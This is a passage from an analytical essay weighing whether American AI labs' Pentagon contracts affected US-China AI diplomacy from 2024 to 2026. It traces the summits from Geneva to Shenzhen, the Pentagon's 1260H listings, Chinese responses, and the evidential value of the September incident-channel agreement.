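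The US has not sanctioned the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions with these contracts, though JOUAV, a leading vendor in the study, is on the 1260H list. Section 1260H doesn't cover companies with no American business, so a PLA contract alone is not enough to put a company on the list. The published entries suggest that a company can also be listed without one.

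### How far the parallel goes

The listings show that at least one government gives more weight to companies' business and institutional ties to a rival's military than to what the companies say. This makes it more plausible that Beijing could do the same. But the companies denied having these ties, so evidence of a tie directly contradicted them. OpenAI's Pentagon award doesn't contradict its call for international inspectors in the same way. Neither the law nor any published entry mentions AI safety pledges, so the list can't show how Washington would weigh a Chinese lab's pledge against its military contracts.

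Outsiders also can't tell from a listing how strongly the Pentagon believes its accusation. Suppose officials think that missing a real PLA supplier is nine times as bad as listing an innocent company. They should list any company they think is more than 10 percent likely to be a supplier, because at 10 percent the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Wrongly listing a company does little harm to the Pentagon itself, so its real threshold may be low. Beijing could likewise take precautions against an American lab because of a contract that barely changed its opinion of the lab.

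Differences in law and company independence also weaken the parallel. American officials worry that a Chinese company can't refuse its government, so military ties alarm them even if the company's leaders are peaceful. The common argument about US labs assumes that a lab can refuse a defense contract, because otherwise signing one would reveal little about its leaders.

Washington was suspicious of Chinese companies but still talked to their government. It held its AI dialogue with Beijing in September 2026, three months after listing Alibaba and Baidu.

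### The Chinese reply

The Chinese Embassy in Washington accused the United States of using national security as an excuse for discriminatory trade measures. Gao Lingyun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called the Pentagon's approach "list-first, evidence-later" (Tao, 2026, *US judge's halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec*). He was right about WuXi, but CSET's study started with the evidence.

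Shi's essay on the "digital-military-industrial complex" and Chinese comments on Anthropic's punishment both suggest a broader reply, that the United States now does what it accuses China of doing. Asia Times, which doesn't speak for Beijing, also argues that both powers increasingly depend on private technology companies for military advantage. There is a good deal of truth in this. The Pentagon has hired four frontier labs, the Army has commissioned technology executives as officers, and Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits.

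The reply shows that Washington is inconsistent, but not that it is wrong about Chinese companies. It also leaves out the courts. A judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully, though another court upheld a second designation. A judge in Washington made the Pentagon stop calling a Chinese company part of the Chinese military. The Global Times article that quotes Gao also says Chinese experts advise more companies to defend themselves by legal means, which suggests that these experts don't think American judges simply do what the Pentagon wants.

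## What governments did after the contracts

If the labs' defense contracts made Beijing less willing to cooperate, its later behavior should show it. The two governments might have talked about AI less often, or talked without agreeing on anything. Chinese negotiators might have complained about the contracts. Or the Chinese military might have bought AI faster in response, as one would expect from Qi Haotian's essay in the Tsinghua collection.

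### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and national security officials led both delegations. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides published no agreement and set no date for another round. Anthropic's deal with Palantir came six months later, so the talks had produced little even before the labs took on much defense work.

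On November 16, 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Meta had opened its Llama models to the US military 12 days earlier, and Anthropic and Palantir had announced their deal nine days earlier. The agreement is very weak evidence against the claim, because officials usually negotiate such a sentence long before their leaders meet, and nine days gave Beijing little time to notice a press release, let alone change its policy. The Lima statement therefore belongs with Geneva in the "before" half of the comparison.

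### A 28-month gap

The next official AI talks did not take place until September 2026, 28 months after the previous ones. Quartz (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described them in advance as the first under President Trump. The four Pentagon awards of 2025 fall in the middle of that gap. This timing fits the common argument better than anything else in the record.

But the gap in talks began before the contracts. The Biden administration held no second round in the six months between Geneva and the Palantir deal. Trump took office in January 2025 and began a tariff war with China that spring, which would have disrupted talks on almost any subject.

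Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025 (ICAS, 2026), more than three months after all four labs had received their Pentagon awards. The meeting dealt mainly with tariffs and rare earths and produced no agreement on AI. China's published account nevertheless lists AI among the fields where the two countries had good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting fraud and infectious disease. This didn't commit Xi to anything, but he could easily have left AI off the list if he had concluded from the contracts that cooperation was pointless.

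### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Xiao and colleagues note that he and Xi agreed there to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, some of them American, were less sure how useful the new channels would be.

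The summit gave Beijing an obvious opportunity to object to the companies' military work, since the Pentagon had announced its classified-network agreements with seven of them less than two weeks earlier. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, one of the seven, attended. His presence suggests that Beijing doesn't shun every company that works for the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat Altman or Amodei, because China wanted access to Nvidia's products.

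The first round of the dialogue took place in New York in September. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Chinese state media called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

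Beijing responded within a week. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, hold another round in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical in wording, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government writes "AI". Governments usually negotiate matching texts before publishing them, so the agreement is more than two separate expressions of goodwill.

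The agreement was still small. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

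The choice of negotiators may explain some of what the talks left out. Bessent runs the Treasury, and his Chinese counterpart in the trade talks is Vice Premier He Lifeng. A commerce ministry spokesman placed the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials who spend most of their time on tariffs have less reason than generals to bring up a Pentagon software contract. The governments handled military crises separately. They agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

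### What Shenzhen produced

On November 10, before the presidents' next meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. A week later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

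Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, much as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had recommended in June.

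Beijing's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI "under human control", but it does not mention military AI. The two accounts may differ only in emphasis, since a rule that covers all AI would cover weapons too. Or Bessent may have described a friendly conversation as a firmer agreement than it was. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

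Even Bessent's version is ambiguous, because he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions". Under the second, looser wording, an officer could order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets, because a human would have launched the operation. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare was stricter. The US government offered Beijing this loose verbal promise about human control five months after its June directive against company limits.

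BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview supports it. On the same day, Trump was still opposing global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and no public account of the promised November round as a separate event has turned up.

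The table sets each meeting beside the military work that American AI companies had taken on by then.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Companies' military work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views | OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Meta and Anthropic deals, both less than two weeks old |
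| October 2025 | Trump and Xi in Busan | No agreement | Four Pentagon awards |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Plan for a dialogue between governments | Seven companies newly approved for classified networks |
| September 2026 | Officials in New York, then Trump and Xi in Washington | First round of the dialogue, plan for an incident channel | The same, plus a US directive against company limits |
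| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military action, according to Bessent | The same |

The companies' military work and the list of AI agreements both grew over these 30 months (last two columns). This doesn't show that the contracts helped the diplomacy, but if they had seriously harmed it, we would not expect both to have grown.

### What Beijing complained about

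No public account of these meetings mentions the labs' contracts. Chinese negotiators may have raised them in private, and published summaries omit a great deal. But Beijing does use its summaries to complain. After Geneva, it publicized its objection to American technology restrictions. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the September summit, Xi urges caution over Taiwan and argues that the two countries should learn from each other's strengths in AI, "not guard against each other". Foreign Minister Wang Yi added afterward that the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly.

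These complaints concern what Washington does to China and to Chinese companies. Beijing may care less about the work OpenAI or Google does for the Pentagon. It might also avoid the subject so as not to invite questions about its own military's suppliers.

In August, Yuyuantantian set the condition that Washington first prove American AI companies were subject to the same safety rules, which was the closest thing to a demand about those companies. The New York talks went ahead three weeks later with no public sign that Washington had proved this. Either Yuyuantantian was not speaking for the negotiators on this point, or it was stating an opening position they were willing to give up.

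### Chinese military buying since 2024

CSET's count of the Chinese military's AI contracts ends in December 2024, a month after Anthropic's deal with Palantir. No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 has turned up, so it is not yet clear whether the military began buying AI faster.

Researchers could answer that question fairly easily by extending the count. CSET found about 119 contract notices a month. If the monthly number varied only by chance, a lasting 10 percent increase would probably be noticeable within six months, when researchers would find about 785 notices instead of 714. Purchasing is less regular than that, because military units have budget deadlines and may stop publishing notices they consider sensitive, but a large change should still be visible.

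Explaining an increase would be much harder. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone could download, which gave military units something better to buy or build on. A year later the US military was reportedly using Claude in Venezuela and Iran. A Chinese general reading about those operations might well want a similar system, but he would be reacting to what the American military had done with AI in war, and hardly at all to the $2 million that the Pentagon committed to each lab at signing.

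### Too many things changed at once

A before-and-after comparison cannot easily isolate the contracts' effect, because other things also changed between 2024 and 2026. The United States changed presidents, and the new president rejected global AI rules but liked to deal with Xi in person. The two countries also fought a tariff war and then agreed to a truce, which now runs until January 10, 2027. The truce gave both a good reason to avoid disputes over other subjects.

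Washington also kept changing its chip controls, tightening them again on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy with a license. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as the main tests of the détente. Any of these probably matters more to Beijing than a software contract signed in 2025.

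Meanwhile, the models became much more capable. More powerful AI frightens rival governments, but it also gives them more to discuss. Many officials in 2024 would have thought an incident channel premature. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and Chinese officials were privately worried about it. Rising capability could therefore have led to the September agreement even if the contracts made one less likely.

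According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. People who believe this think they are negotiating from strength, which gives them a reason to talk that doesn't depend on trusting American labs.

No one can observe the talks that would have taken place without the contracts, but the record can still help rule out some effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the two governments had a 70 percent chance of agreeing on an incident channel in 2026 if the contracts did no harm, but only a 10 percent chance if the contracts had seriously damaged the relationship. An observer who considered these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should lower the estimated chance of serious damage from 50 percent to 12.5 percent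 after the agreement. If the contracts instead did slight damage that reduced the chance of agreement from 70 percent to 60, an observer undecided between slight damage and none would lower the estimated chance of slight damage only from 50 percent to about 46.

The September agreement is good evidence that the contracts didn't have a large effect, but it is nearly useless for detecting a small one. Under signaling theory, we would expect a small effect, because most labs were willing to sign the contracts whether or not they were sincere.

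Comparing AI with other subjects might give a little evidence of whether the Pentagon's contracts held back cooperation on AI, because the trade truce and the friendship between the two presidents should have helped talks on every subject. The same summits produced a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment, whereas the AI talks produced a channel without any announced staff. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is much easier to agree on than AI or chips, which could explain the difference with or without the contracts.

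### Two readings of the same record

On one reading, the contracts did not prevent cooperation. This is literally true, because the governments agreed to more on AI after the contracts than before. The contracts also seem unlikely to have been a serious obstacle, since much harsher measures were not. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and the listing of Alibaba and Baidu did not stop the New York talks.

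A defender of the common argument can reply that a government that had stopped believing American labs might want agreements like these, which are narrow and official and rely very little on companies' promises. The published texts give the labs no role. The governments planned only to exchange testing methods, and did not take up Musk's idea that American and Chinese firms test one another's models. China's foreign ministry also continues to favor the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

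A government that had never thought much about the labs' sincerity might have done the same. States normally make agreements with other states, and the Geneva talks, held before any of the four labs had announced a major defense deal, were just as official and even narrower. There is no sign that Beijing considered a larger role for the companies and then rejected it because of their contracts. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails would also have kept the agreement small, whatever Beijing wanted.

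The labs can't claim much credit for the agreement either. Bessent proposed the planned channel to the Chinese three days before Altman and Amodei requested what looks like a more ambitious version of it at the UN on September 23.

The contracts may matter more once the channel is in use. If a model behaves dangerously, the company that runs it will often find out first, so an American warning to Beijing may start with a report from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese officials will have to decide whether the report is complete and may wonder whether the Pentagon influenced it. They may also doubt that Washington would tell them about an accident on a classified military network. The published agreement does not specify whether the channel covers such accidents.
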